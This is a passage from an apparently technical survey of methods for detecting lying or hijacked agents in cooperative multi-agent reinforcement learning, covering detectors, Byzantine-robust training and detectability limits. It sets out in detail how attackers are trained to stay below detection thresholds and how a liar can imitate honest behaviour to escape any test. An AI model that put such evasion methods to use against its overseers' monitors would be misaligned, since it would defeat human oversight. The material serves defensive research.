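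This comparison is limited evidence about the filter of Mitchell and colleagues, because Piazza and Behzadan used a much simpler one, which rejects a message when the length of its vector exceeds a fixed limit. Mitchell and colleagues had already tried such a cut-off in a task where six agents each see part of a photograph and decide whether it shows a plane or a car. Against a liar that kept its messages within the normal range, accuracy was 56.3% with the cut-off and 73.5% with the full filter. The full filter might also have worked better after retraining, because Mitchell and colleagues first train the network that encodes messages and then leave it unchanged while the policy learns. If a team were retrained in the same way, its honest messages would keep their old form.

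Piazza and Behzadan also separated the effect of the lies from the effect of having a self-interested agent on the grid. When they made that agent send correct messages, the team did about as well as when the agent sent none. Most of the damage therefore came from the false messages, and a checker can reduce that damage by ignoring the sender.

### More false positives than false negatives

Agents using the check wrongly distrusted cooperative teammates more often than they wrongly trusted the self-interested one. In the published summary, Piazza and Behzadan describe the defence as "prone to distrust". But they give the errors as average counts rather than rates, and the counts alone don't show that the check was more likely to misjudge an honest agent than a liar. Each cooperative agent had two honest teammates to judge and only one liar. If it judged each of them 100 times and was wrong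 10% of the time about both kinds, it would wrongly distrust honest teammates 20 times and wrongly trust the liar 10 times.

The checker is likely to produce false positives, though. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's design, an agent's move depends on its own observation and on the messages it receives. As Piazza and Behzadan describe the algorithm, the checker gives its policy only the teammate's observation. Suppose an honest agent sees unvisited squares to its left but learns from a neighbour that another agent is about to cover them. It goes right, and the checker, which predicted left, counts a mismatch. Distrust could make this worse, because two honest agents that trust different teammates act on different information and become harder for each other to predict.

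A false positive makes the team discard a useful message, while a false negative lets it accept a lie. Lies did so much damage in the coverage task that some false positives may be worth accepting there. They would be less acceptable in path planning, where agents need honest messages to avoid one another and those messages raised the score from 22.4 to 29.1.

After the team had adapted, the check's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of liars caught, rose over the course of an episode. The filter's score levelled off, most likely because its false positives kept increasing in number.

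### What the design takes for granted

When teammates run different policies, the checker needs access to all of them. Piazza and Behzadan suggest that agents could publish their policies, much as people put public encryption keys on a shared server. But a published policy lets a liar work out which moves will match its lie, whereas a public encryption key doesn't help an attacker read messages.

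They also assume that a third party can verify where each agent is. On the coverage grid, an agent's action is a move from one square to the next, so verified positions reveal its actions too. Verification removes the weakness of the road-alert schemes, in which a car could report a false position to match its false alert. But checking positions requires cameras or other infrastructure that no agent on the team can tamper with.

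Giving up a compact learned code may become less of a disadvantage. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) proposes replacing neural messages with symbolic ones that are readable and resistant to transmission errors, though it doesn't test agents' claims against their actions.

A single move can confirm only a small part of a readable observation. An agent on the grid can move in four directions or wait, so one action conveys at most 2.3 bits of information. In Mitchell and colleagues' version of the task, the observation is a map of 256 squares showing which ones hold obstacles or have been visited. Most of those squares have little influence on the next move. An agent about to go left to an unvisited square beside it could falsely report that squares at the far right of its map had been visited, and going left would still be the best move. If its teammates then avoided the right-hand side,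 the agent could visit it later.

The liar in the experiment had no incentive to learn such lies, because it trained beside a team that didn't check anyone. The results therefore correspond to Mitchell and colleagues' naive case. Mitchell and colleagues' omniscient liar lowered coverage from 64.9% to 56.5% against the message filter, and an agent trained against the action check might do similar damage. Piazza and Behzadan tried, with little success, to craft adversarial messages that made the other agents' networks choose particular moves, which is a different task from picking a lie that fits one's own next move. Later studies trained adversaries to pass detectors, but those detectors predict actions without using any claim.

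All the evidence also comes from one environment, where self-interested and cooperative agents both want to visit new squares. The check therefore has to detect lies from small differences between their routes. If the liar's goal were quite different from the team's, its actions might reveal the lie sooner. An agent that sent truthful messages but acted selfishly would then lose trust too, because the check can't distinguish a false claim from a departure from the policy.

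### Two equally good actions

The value test measures how good an action was, whereas a likelihood ratio depends on how probable it was. The two can differ considerably, even with a perfect critic. Suppose an agent makes a false claim about what it observed, and what it actually saw leads it to go right with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1. The table shows three ways the policy might act on the claimed observation.

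| Policy after the claimed observation | Observed move | Value test | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right are equally good, and it chooses each half the time | Right | Consistent | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 |
| Left and right are equally good, but it chooses left 98% of the time and right 2% | Right | Consistent | 0.9/0.02 = 45 |
| Waiting is much worse than moving, but it waits 10% of the time | Wait | Inconsistent | 0.1/0.1 = 1 |

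In the first case, a move to the right provides no evidence under the value test, however often the agent makes it. Under the likelihood test, each move to the right slightly raises the checker's suspicion, and eight would take it from 1% to just over 50%. A single wait would prove the claim false, because the policy never waits after that observation.

Which test is better in the second case depends on how well the checker knows the policy. Training can settle arbitrarily on one of two equally good moves. If the teammate runs exactly the same network, going right is strong evidence that it saw something else. But an honest teammate trained separately might have settled on going right, and a ratio of 45 would then be a false alarm. The value test tolerates such harmless differences. Piazza and Behzadan's method loses part of this advantage because its trust update requires an exact match.

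In the third case, the value test penalizes an honest agent for a random choice that its policy allows. The move is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it should not affect trust. Piazza and Behzadan avoid this problem by making their agents always choose the most probable move. For random policies, they suggest measuring KL divergences during training and using the average as the threshold, but they didn't test this. The average is a low threshold for an alarm, since honest agents would exceed it about half the time if the measurements were spread evenly around it.

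Choosing ρ is also difficult, because the same gap in value can mean different things at different times. At the start of a coverage episode, almost every direction leads to unvisited squares, so the moves may all fall within ρ and any claim will pass. Near the end, one direction may lead to the last unvisited corner. A small ρ catches more lies early, but it makes the check more sensitive to errors in the critic, which has to estimate values for false observations that may be unlike anything it was trained on.

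Value estimates can also help test a message before anyone acts on it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) does this in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. It examines requests for a specific order, such as Austria asking Italy for support in Serbia. It uses the value function of CICERO, an existing Diplomacy program, to estimate the outcomes of different moves, and warns the recipient if the request may be deceptive. Diplomacy players have no shared cooperative policy, so the method considers what the players stand to gain instead of what a loyal teammate would do.

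### Predicting the message from the sender's behaviour

TrustCommNet, which Parada and Angeloudis describe in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (2024), predicts a message from the sender's position and past behaviour. Piazza and Behzadan's method works in the opposite direction, predicting an action from a message. TrustCommNet was designed for self-driving cars that exchange encoded messages, and it doesn't need a readable observation.

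Each car runs a network that predicts another car's message from that car's current position and orientation and a stored memory of that car. A second network, TrustNet, compares the prediction with the actual message and gives the sender a trust score. If the score falls below a threshold, the receiver blocks the message and builds a replacement from the predicted message and its own observation. A scheduler then selects which cars should communicate. *SAIGuard* (2026) has a similar general design but protects teams of language models.

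Parada and Angeloudis compared TrustCommNet with two earlier learned communication systems, MAGIC and IC3Net, in a driving simulator where cars could communicate over up to 60 metres. An attacker made small changes to the numbers in a message, calculated to make the receivers' worst moves more likely. It attacked only when a driving policy strongly preferred one move, since an error is likely to matter more then. All three systems completed more than 99% of test episodes before the attacks began, and none had trained against the attacker. The table gives their success rates under attack.

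| System | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging | Intersection, five attackers among eight cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 75.5% | 34.0% | 32.5% | 3.8% |
| MAGIC | 90.8% | 52.0% | 84.0% | 45.1% |
| TrustCommNet | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 99.3% |

These results measure driving, and Parada and Angeloudis report no detection rate or false positive rate. A wrongly blocked message may do little harm, because the receiver replaces it with a prediction, so the system could drive well while blocking many honest cars. The same doubt applies to the result with five attackers, when only three of the eight cars were sending unaltered messages. The published comparison doesn't include a run with every message blocked, which would show how much the cars needed one another's messages.

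The attacks also made only small changes to otherwise genuine messages. A car inventing a complete and plausible scene to suit its position would be a different kind of attack, and Parada and Angeloudis leave other kinds to future work.

Predicting messages in this way is hardest when a message contains new information. Suppose a car comes round a bend, sees a stalled vehicle and reports it. The predictor could not have expected this from the car's position or earlier behaviour. TrustNet would measure a large difference between the expected and actual messages, and might replace the report with one that shows a clear road. The consistency check would have to wait for the car's next action. If the car then braked, as the cooperative policy requires in front of a stalled vehicle, the braking would be evidence that the report was honest.

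## Predicting a teammate's actions without its report, 2023 to 2026

A checker has no claim to test when teammates exchange encoded messages or none at all. An attacker may also take over an agent's movements without changing its messages. In both cases, the checker can still use its own observations to predict what a teammate should do. For example, a hunter that sees the prey run left can expect its partner to cut the prey off on that side, so a partner that keeps going right is behaving unusually. The checker can learn what to expect by watching the team while every member works properly, so it needs neither readable messages nor a copy of the partner's policy.

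The checker has to predict the partner's action from a different observation than the one the partner acts on, so the overlap between the two observations limits how accurate the prediction can be.

### A score for unusual behaviour

Kazari and colleagues built a detector of this kind in 2023. Once the team has finished training, each agent trains a recurrent neural network for every teammate, so a team of ten needs 90 networks. Each network outputs a probability for every action the teammate could take next. It keeps a running summary of its past inputs, so its prediction can draw on everything the agent has observed in the episode.

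The detector divides the probability of the action the teammate took by the probability of the likeliest action. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the last w steps:

normality score = average of ln( p(action taken) / p(likeliest action) )

The highest possible score is 0, and the checker flags the teammate if its score falls below a threshold. Dividing by the probability of the most likely action prevents false alarms about agents that choose evenly among many options, because each of those options scores 0.

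The following example uses invented numbers and a threshold of −1.5.

| Step | Probability of action taken | Probability of likeliest action | Log ratio | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −2.77 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −3.40 | −1.57 |

The third action alone isn't enough for an alarm, but the fourth takes the average below the threshold.

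Unlike a likelihood ratio, this score doesn't compare two hypotheses, so it measures how unusual an action is but not whether a fault or an attack would explain it better. An honest agent's expected score also depends on the situation. If the policy chooses one action 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each, an honest agent averages −0.55. If all five actions are equally likely, it always scores 0. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter in some situations than in others.

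### Results against attackers that ignore the detector

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four scenarios. Two were battles in the video game StarCraft II, one was a hunt by three agents, and one was a foraging task in which five agents collected four food items on an 8 × 8 grid. In each, the attacker controlled one team member.

The first tests used two existing attacks. The action attack trains a policy to minimize the team's reward and makes the victim follow it. The observation attack alters what the victim sees so that its own network tends to choose the harmful actions. The table gives the AUC for each attack.

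| Scenario | Team size | Action attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, "2s3z" | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, "MMM" | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Hunt | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the ten-agent battle, where episodes could last up to 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to 0. When the attacks started at a random time in the first half of the episode, it took about 20 steps or fewer to detect them.

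These results come from averaging the score over the whole episode so far, which can hide an attack that starts late. Suppose a teammate scores −0.1 per step for 50 steps and −3 per step after an attacker takes over. With a threshold of −1.5, the average over the whole episode triggers an alarm 47 steps after the takeover, while an average over the last ten steps triggers one after five. But a short average fluctuates more when nothing is wrong. To keep false positives at 1%, Kazari and colleagues had to lower the threshold for short windows, which delayed detection.

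### An attacker trained to stay above the threshold

They then trained an attacker with access to the detector and to the probability each teammate assigns to each of the attacker's possible actions. A real attacker would rarely have this much information, since the predictions depend on what the teammates have observed. They gave the attacker this access because a detector that can withstand it should also withstand less informed attackers.

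The attacker tries to minimize the team's total reward while keeping its expected score with every observer at or above that observer's threshold at every step. Kazari and colleagues call an attack that meets this constraint "expectedly undetectable", but it can still be detected. If the expected score is exactly at the threshold, the actual score could fall below it in about half of all episodes at any given step, and a single such step triggers the alarm.

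The exact problem is intractable because a moving average depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. A looser constraint on the discounted total of the log ratios, in which later steps count for less, therefore replaces the step-by-step constraint. Every attack that meets the original constraint also meets the looser one, so the most harmful attack under the looser constraint does at least as much damage. This gives the defender an upper limit on the damage from expectedly undetectable attacks, provided training finds that most harmful attack, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

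To solve the looser problem, they gave the attacker this reward at each step:

attacker's reward = −(team's reward) + Σ λᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the log ratio that observer i computes for the attacker's action, and the multiplier λᵢ sets how much weight the attacker gives that observer. Between rounds of training, the procedure raises λᵢ if the attacker has broken the constraint for observer i and lowers it if the attacker has satisfied it with a margin.

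Suppose four observers each give an action a log ratio of −3, and the action would lower the team's score by 1 point with no later effects. With every λ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.6, so the attacker gains by taking the action. With every λ at 0.1, the penalty is 1.2, so the attacker does better to act normally. When every λ is 0, the attacker ignores the detector and the method reduces to the ordinary action attack.

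In three of the four scenarios, larger multipliers made the attacker more cautious and harder to detect, but only by moving its behaviour closer to the victim's normal policy, which also improved the team's performance.

### Full damage in the foraging task

The exception was foraging, where Kazari and colleagues trained an attacker that did as much damage as the ordinary action attack, but the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. The detector's AUC against the ordinary attack was 0.979. A high AUC against an attacker that doesn't try to avoid detection is therefore poor evidence that the detector will catch one that does.

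They offer two possible explanations. First, the agents' observations may overlap too little for one agent to predict another's actions. If a forager can't tell which food item its teammate is heading for, many of the teammate's moves will look reasonable. Second, the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour causes a large loss. If two agents have to lift an item at the same moment, one that always arrives a step late can spoil every attempt while moving almost normally.

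The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the checkers a better view should raise the detection rate if the first is right, but it may not help much if the second is right, because even a checker with the victim's own observations would see only a small departure from the policy.

### Continuous actions and a constant average

The 2023 detector requires a list of possible actions, but a robot's motor settings can take any value within a range. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends the detector to such continuous actions. Its network predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, which requires 20 output numbers for a robot with five motor settings and 54 for one with nine. Dividing each setting's range into just three intervals would instead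 give 243 combined actions for five settings and 19,683 for nine.

The score is again the log of the predicted density at the actual action, relative to the highest density. With a single setting, it equals

z = −½ ((action − predicted mean) / predicted standard deviation)²

If the network predicts a steering angle of 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, an actual angle of 16 degrees scores −4.5. If an honest agent's actions follow the predicted distribution, its score for d settings has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2. Neither depends on the situation, so this score doesn't have the varying baseline of the earlier one.

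Because the expected average is constant, the detector can use CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in the average of a series. At each step, the detector measures how many standard deviations the score lies below its expected average, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total. With four settings, the expected average is −2 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. If the allowance is 0.5, an action scoring −6 adds 2.33 to the total, so five such actions in a row raise it from zero past an alarm level of 10. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of normal behaviour can't offset an attacker's later actions, as it can when the detector averages over the whole episode.

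A second total tracks scores that are too high. An attacker that always took exactly the predicted average action would get the best possible score from the 2023 detector. But honest behaviour varies more than that, so the attacker would add about 0.91 to the second total at each step and trigger an alarm after 11 steps.

The Gaussian shape can cause errors when a teammate has two good options. Suppose a robot avoids an obstacle by steering at −1 half the time and +1 the other half, and the checker can't tell which it will choose. The best-fitting Gaussian has its mean at 0, so steering straight into the obstacle scores as the most normal action. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks the distribution of actions will have several peaks, and suggest that a centralized detector may work better there. In their tests, normal agents' average scores were close to the theoretical value.

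The network also has to learn how the settings vary together. When it treated each setting as independent, its AUC against an attacker choosing random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in one environment and from 0.84 to 0.53 in another. Each setting of a random action can look normal by itself even though the combination would almost never occur.

### How much damage escapes detection

Kazari and colleagues tested this detector on walking robots that carry a shared load (Multiwalker), two pursuit games (Tag and World Comm) and a row of pistons that move a ball (Pistonball). Its AUC against the ordinary action attack was at least 0.993 in all four environments. They also tested it against random actions, small harmful changes to the victim's normal actions, and two evasive attackers trained with different multipliers.

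The next table compares the damage from these attacks with their detectability. Damage is the team's loss of reward as a percentage of its loss under the ordinary action attack, calculated from the published rewards. The AUC follows in brackets.

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 66% (0.995) | 91% (0.843) | 66% (0.677) | 18% (0.997) |
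| Small changes | 32% (0.674) | 31% (0.653) | 27% (0.884) | 9% (0.581) |
| Evasive attacker 1 | 89% (0.929) | 99% (0.988) | 90% (0.992) | 91% (0.907) |
| Evasive attacker 2 | 81% (0.954) | 88% (0.968) | 69% (0.912) | 61% (0.876) |

They conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. The evasive attackers fit this conclusion reasonably well, since none combined great damage with an AUC near 0.5. The simpler attacks fit it less well. Random actions in World Comm caused two-thirds of the maximum loss at an AUC of 0.677, and the small changes in Multiwalker and Tag caused nearly a third of the maximum loss at an AUC of about 0.66. These results don't settle the problem found in foraging, because foraging has discrete actions and wasn't one of the environments tested.

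The new detector beat the 2023 version in 16 of the 20 comparisons, which used the 2023 version adapted by dividing the actions into intervals. The 2023 version did better against random actions and small changes in the two pursuit games. The new detector also worked with two victims at once, with AUCs of at least 0.983, even though Kazari and colleagues counted a success only when it detected both.

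### The first agent flagged may be a victim

One agent's failure can also make its teammates' actions harder to predict. For example, a hijacked hunter might drive the prey into a corner where the team has never caught it before, which puts the honest hunters in an unfamiliar situation. The false positive rates above come from episodes without an attack, so they don't measure how often the detector would flag honest teammates during one.

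Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, look for the agent where a failure began, which they call "Patient-0". This agent may fail slowly, while a later one fails dramatically. The first stage of their method measures how sharply each agent's policy would respond to a small change in its observation. An agent becomes a suspect when this sensitivity rises well above its normal range, and the earliest suspect is the first candidate for Patient-0.

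The second stage tests that candidate using the critics, the networks that estimate future reward during training. It uses a critic's derivatives to calculate how strongly each teammate's action affects the candidate, and whether the effect grows faster as the action changes more. If another agent had a strong and growing effect just before the alarm, the method moves to that agent and repeats the search. In one simulated case, the attack on agent 3 began at step 5, but agent 1 triggered the first alarm at step 7, and the second stage traced the failure back to agent 3.

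Shefin and colleagues tested the method on a StarCraft II battle and two versions of a navigation task, with teams trained by two algorithms. The first stage alone identified the source in 84.0% to 99.1% of episodes, and both stages together did so in 88.2% to 99.4%. When the first alarm pointed to a downstream agent, the second stage corrected it in 40% to 71% of cases. It did worst with five navigating agents, probably because they influenced one another only weakly.

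The method assumes that each failure has a single source. It also requires access to every agent's policy and to suitable critics, so it suits an investigator examining a recorded episode better than a robot watching its teammates. It can locate where the failure started, called Patient-0, but it doesn't distinguish a broken sensor from a deliberate attack.

### Finding the odd traffic signal

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) compares agents with one another instead of predicting each agent's next action. The agents are simulated traffic signals that each control one intersection and share information through a learned communication network. Some are "Byzantine", meaning that a fault or an attack may make them behave in any way at all.

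BARD-MARL first sorts the traffic signals' observations into eight typical situations. For each signal, it builds a graph of the actions the signal took in each situation and what came next. A signal stuck on one phase produces an unusually simple graph. It also measures how far each signal's use of its communication links differs from a standard level. An isolation forest then divides the signals into groups by repeated random splits. A signal that ends up alone after only a few splits is unlike the rest, so it gets a high suspicion score.

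The combined method worked much better in a large network, which had more normal signals for comparison. Its mean AUC across all attacks was 0.581 with 25 signals and 0.727 with 100. In the larger network, it averaged 0.905 against signals stuck on one phase and 0.889 against compromised signals that all aimed for the same phase. It did little better than chance against inverted queue readings (0.571) and random sensor noise (0.541). Communication evidence alone had a mean AUC of 0.340 in the larger network, worse than chance.

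The highest AUC, 0.982 for both stuck and coordinated signals, came from networks of 100 signals in which 10 were bad. Murimi set the detector to flag ten signals, the correct number, which a city wouldn't know in advance. On average, between seven and eight of the flagged signals were bad and the rest were normal. The detector also used every signal's observations, actions and rewards, which is far more than one signal can observe of another.

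Disconnecting the flagged traffic signals from the communication network did not reliably improve traffic, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse. A disconnected signal still controls its intersection, and if its reports were accurate, its neighbours lose useful information.

### Protecting the team without naming the culprit

A team can also change its behaviour before it is sure who is at fault. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train agents to act on their current beliefs about which teammates have turned adversarial. For example, a robot that estimates a 30% chance that its partner is compromised can avoid plans that would fail badly without that partner.

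Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, object that this approach prepares a team only for the worst possible adversary, while a teammate with a faulty motor or an attacker with a different goal may behave differently. Their method, BATPAL, trains the team against adversaries of varying severity. Suppose a team scores 100 when everyone cooperates and 20 under the most harmful attack. An attack that lowers the score to 60 causes half the maximum loss, so its severity is 0.5. BATPAL divides this scale into levels, trains the most harmful adversary it can find within each, and trains the team to adapt to its estimates of which member is the adversary and at which severity level.

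This builds on the trade-off in the 2023 experiments, where more harmful attacks tended to look less normal. Kazari and Dán also prove that, when states are fully observable, attacks with very different effects on the team must differ in behaviour by at least a certain amount. They report that BATPAL outperformed earlier methods against a wide variety of attacks. A team that adapts gradually doesn't need a threshold for excluding a teammate, although its beliefs can still be wrong.

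Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, plan around compromised agents without identifying them. In their model, a central planner announces an action for every agent. A fixed but unknown group of compromised agents sees the plan and may substitute other actions. The planner sees the reward and the next state but never the actions the agents took, so it can't run any of the checks described above. Instead, it learns which plans would still work if the compromised agents chose the most damaging actions.

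A planner's experience may not contain the information it needs. For example, a team might have a choice between a northern and a southern route, one of which a compromised robot could block, without the planner knowing which. As long as the robot never blocks anything, both routes work, and the planner can't learn from experience which one is safe. Whatever rule it uses, in at least one of the two possible cases it will choose the vulnerable route at least half the time. Sun and Wang prove more generally that no algorithm can use such feedback to guarantee security if the attacker is free to hold back.

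They divide the planner's shortfall into two parts. One is the gap between what the attacker actually did and the worst it could have done, which the planner can't measure. The other is the loss due to learning, for which they prove an upper limit that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks over time, but the constants are large. For a small problem with 10 steps, 10 states and 4 joint actions, their formula improves on the trivial limit only after more than 80 billion episodes. Learning might be much faster in practice, but the algorithm must also solve an optimization problem in each episode, and they give no efficient method for solving it.

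### Combining the claim, the action and the checker's own view

Each method for learned teams leaves out part of the evidence. Piazza and Behzadan compare a claim with the sender's action, Mitchell and colleagues compare messages with what other agents report, and Kazari and colleagues compare an action with the checker's own observations. An agent that sends false messages but moves normally passes Kazari and colleagues' test, because the test predicts its movements and does not check its messages.

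The example of the robot at the corridor shows what a combination could add. The robot advances 90% of the time if the way is clear and 5% of the time if it is blocked. Suppose the checker has just seen a cart come out of the corridor and considers the corridor 90% likely to be clear. The checker would then expect an honest robot to report "blocked" 10% of the time and to advance 81.5% of the time.

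Two hypothetical robots always report "blocked". The careless one acts on what it sees, so it usually advances. The imitator acts as if its report were true, so it usually waits. For each liar's typical action, the table gives the likelihood ratio between that liar and an honest robot.

| Evidence compared | Careless liar advances | Imitator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and action | 16 | 1 |
| Own observation and action | 1 | 5 |
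| Claim and own observation | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 163 | 10 |

Against the careless liar, all three kinds of evidence together are far stronger than any two. The imitator's action adds nothing once the checker has compared the claim with its own observation, so all the evidence against the imitator comes from the checker's partial view of the corridor. A checker without that view would have to rely on how often corridors are blocked in general.

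The same view can count against an honest robot. If something has blocked the corridor since the cart came out, an honest robot will report "blocked" and wait, just as the imitator does, and the ratio against it is also 10. If a checker's suspicion starts at 1%, two such reports at different corridors would raise it to about 50%. Unexpected news is hard to judge here, as it is for TrustCommNet, so a combined test would have to be somewhat lenient toward it or wait for another witness.

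Piazza and Behzadan's checker can produce false positives when an honest agent acts on a message from someone else. A combination could also reduce these errors, because a network that also used the checker's history could learn to allow for such messages.

None of these studies of learned policies tests all three kinds of evidence together. In 2008, the traffic monitor of Bicchi and colleagues did something similar with hand-written rules. It checked a driver's report of another car against its own sensors before using the report to judge the driver's behaviour. BARD-MARL combines data about communication and behaviour, but it never tests whether a signal's message matches its next action. Combining evidence also doesn't automatically improve detection. In BARD-MARL's smaller network, a simpler baseline that checked only the consistency of messages had a mean AUC of 0.632 over the three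 attacks with available results, compared with 0.612 for the combined method. A test that combined all three kinds of evidence would also have to be tried on an attacker trained against it, as the foraging detector was.

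## Why an exact imitator escapes, and what partial imitation costs, 2021 to 2026

Combining more kinds of evidence helps only if a deceptive agent differs from an honest one in something the checker can observe. The attackers that Kazari and colleagues trained to evade their detector still behaved slightly differently from normal team members. If an agent's claims and actions have exactly the probabilities that an honest agent's would have, no test can do better than chance.

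### The proof

Let h stand for everything the checker has seen by the time it decides, including every claim, every action and anything it observed for itself. An honest, working agent produces the record h with probability P(h), and a deceptive agent produces it with probability Q(h). A test is any rule that flags the agent with some probability f(h) after the checker has seen h. It may use likelihood ratios, a neural network or the toss of a coin. Its error rates are sums over all possible records:

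false positive rate = Σ P(h) f(h)

detection rate = Σ Q(h) f(h)

If Q(h) = P(h) for every record, the two sums are equal, so any test flags these liars and honest agents at the same rate. A test that catches 90% of the liars also flags 90% of honest agents, and reducing false alarms to 1% reduces detection to 1%. The likelihood ratio Q(h)/P(h) is always 1, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change the checker's estimate of whether an agent is lying. A faster computer doesn't help, and neither does watching for longer if the longer records also have equal probabilities.

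When P and Q differ, a test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most half the sum of |P(h) − Q(h)| over all records h. If half the sum is 0.1, a test that flags 5% of honest agents catches at most 15% of liars.

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) state the same limit using the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. When they are identical, a test can do no better than guessing.

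The proof applies to what a particular checker sees. A second checker with a camera in the corridor has a different record, and P and Q may differ there.

### A robot that acts out its lie

Suppose the robot in the corridor example sees a clear corridor, reports "blocked", and then acts as the policy prescribes for a blocked corridor, waiting 95% of the time and advancing 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 for a wait and 0.05/0.05 = 1 for an advance. If a checker only compares claims with actions and its initial suspicion is 1%, its suspicion is still 1% after a thousand such episodes, even though the robot has sent its teammates on a thousand needless detours.

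To imitate exactly, the robot has to give up most of its own chances to use the corridor. That defeats the purpose if it lied to keep the corridor for itself, but it may lose nothing if it only wanted to delay the others. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postman faced a similar choice when he had to write and deliver a decoy letter.

Waiting every time would expose the robot. An honest robot waits at a blocked corridor 95% of the time, so each wait is 1/0.95 times as likely to come from a robot that always waits. After 90 waits in a row, the evidence favors a robot that always waits by about 100 to 1.

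### Keeping the number of lies in line

An imitator must also make each claim about as often as an honest robot would. If 10% of corridors are blocked, an honest robot reports "blocked" at 10% of them. A robot that reports "blocked" at 20% may act consistently with every report, but a checker that counts reports will have 100-to-1 evidence against it after about 104 corridors on average.

To keep its number of "blocked" reports normal, the robot has to leave out one true "blocked" report for every false one it adds. If 100 of 1,000 corridors are blocked, it could report 100 clear corridors as "blocked" if it also reported all 100 blocked ones as "clear".

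Those false "clear" reports are dangerous for the liar because it has to act as if they were true, which means driving at an obstacle 90% of the time. Any teammate that believes the report will find the obstacle too. A false "blocked" report is safer because it keeps away the teammates that could disprove it. The reports must also be consistent over time. If obstacles usually stay for an hour, a robot that reports one appearing and vanishing every few minutes will stand out even if its total is right.

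Exact imitation is therefore hard to maintain, but a robot that lies rarely may not need it. Suppose it adds one false "blocked" report per 1,000 corridors and otherwise tells the truth. Its share of "blocked" reports rises from 10% to 10.1%. A checker that only counts reports would need more than 800,000 corridors on average to get 100-to-1 evidence of lying, and the robot would have lied more than 800 times by then. The checker would also need to know the true share of blocked corridors more precisely than most teams could.

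### The cost of a small departure

A liar that wants some use of the corridor can imitate only partly. Suppose that after a false "blocked" report it waits with probability 0.85, where the policy says 0.95. It then advances 15% of the time instead of 5%. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 for an advance and ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11 for a wait. The average over this liar's actions is the KL divergence:

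0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11 ≈ 0.07 nats per claim

A nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural. Evidence of 100 to 1 is ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats, so at 0.07 nats per claim the checker needs about 4.6/0.07 ≈ 66 claims on average. The true average is slightly higher because the final advance usually takes the total past 4.6. In 66 claims, an honest robot would advance about three times and this liar about ten.

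The table below repeats the calculation for other liars. The last column is the number of times the liar advanced beyond what an honest robot would have done.

| Chance of advancing after "blocked" | Nats per claim | Claims needed for 100 to 1 | Extra advances by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 0.070 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 223 | 11 |
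| 6% | 0.001 | about 4,600 | 46 |
| 5% | 0 | never | none |

When a liar's behavior differs only slightly from an honest teammate's, halving the difference makes detection take about four times as long. The liar then uses the corridor less often, but more times in total before the checker has strong evidence. Mixing lies with true reports has a similar effect. If half of the 15% liar's "blocked" reports are true, it advances after 10% of them overall, and the checker needs 223 reports instead of 66.

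These figures assume that the checker is testing for the kind of liar it is watching. A checker that expects a careless liar, which advances 90% of the time, counts each wait as strong evidence of honesty. When it watches the liar that advances 15% of the time, its log ratio falls by about 1.5 per claim on average, so it becomes more confident that the robot is honest. The checker has to consider a range of possible liars to avoid this.

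A long test also needs an accurate policy. A worn but honest robot advances at 10% of blocked corridors. A checker testing for the 15% liar would accumulate evidence of 100 to 1 against this robot after about 470 true reports on average. If honest robots vary by a few percentage points, the checker can't reliably catch liars that depart from the policy by the same amount.

### Harm and detectability

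*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies how an attacker should weigh an attack's effect against the risk of detection. The attacker sits between a decision-maker and the process it controls, sees the current state, and can replace each chosen action with another. The decision-maker knows what it chose and what state followed, but not which action took effect. It can detect the attack only by noticing that the states no longer follow its choices with the usual probabilities.

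Earlier attacks limited how far the attacker could change each action. Russo and Proutiere object that a small change can be conspicuous in a predictable process and a large one invisible in a noisy process. They instead limit the information rate I, which is the KL divergence per step between the attacked and normal processes. If the victim accepts a false alarm once every T steps on average, then for large T its worst-case average delay in detecting the attack is at least about

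ln(T) / I

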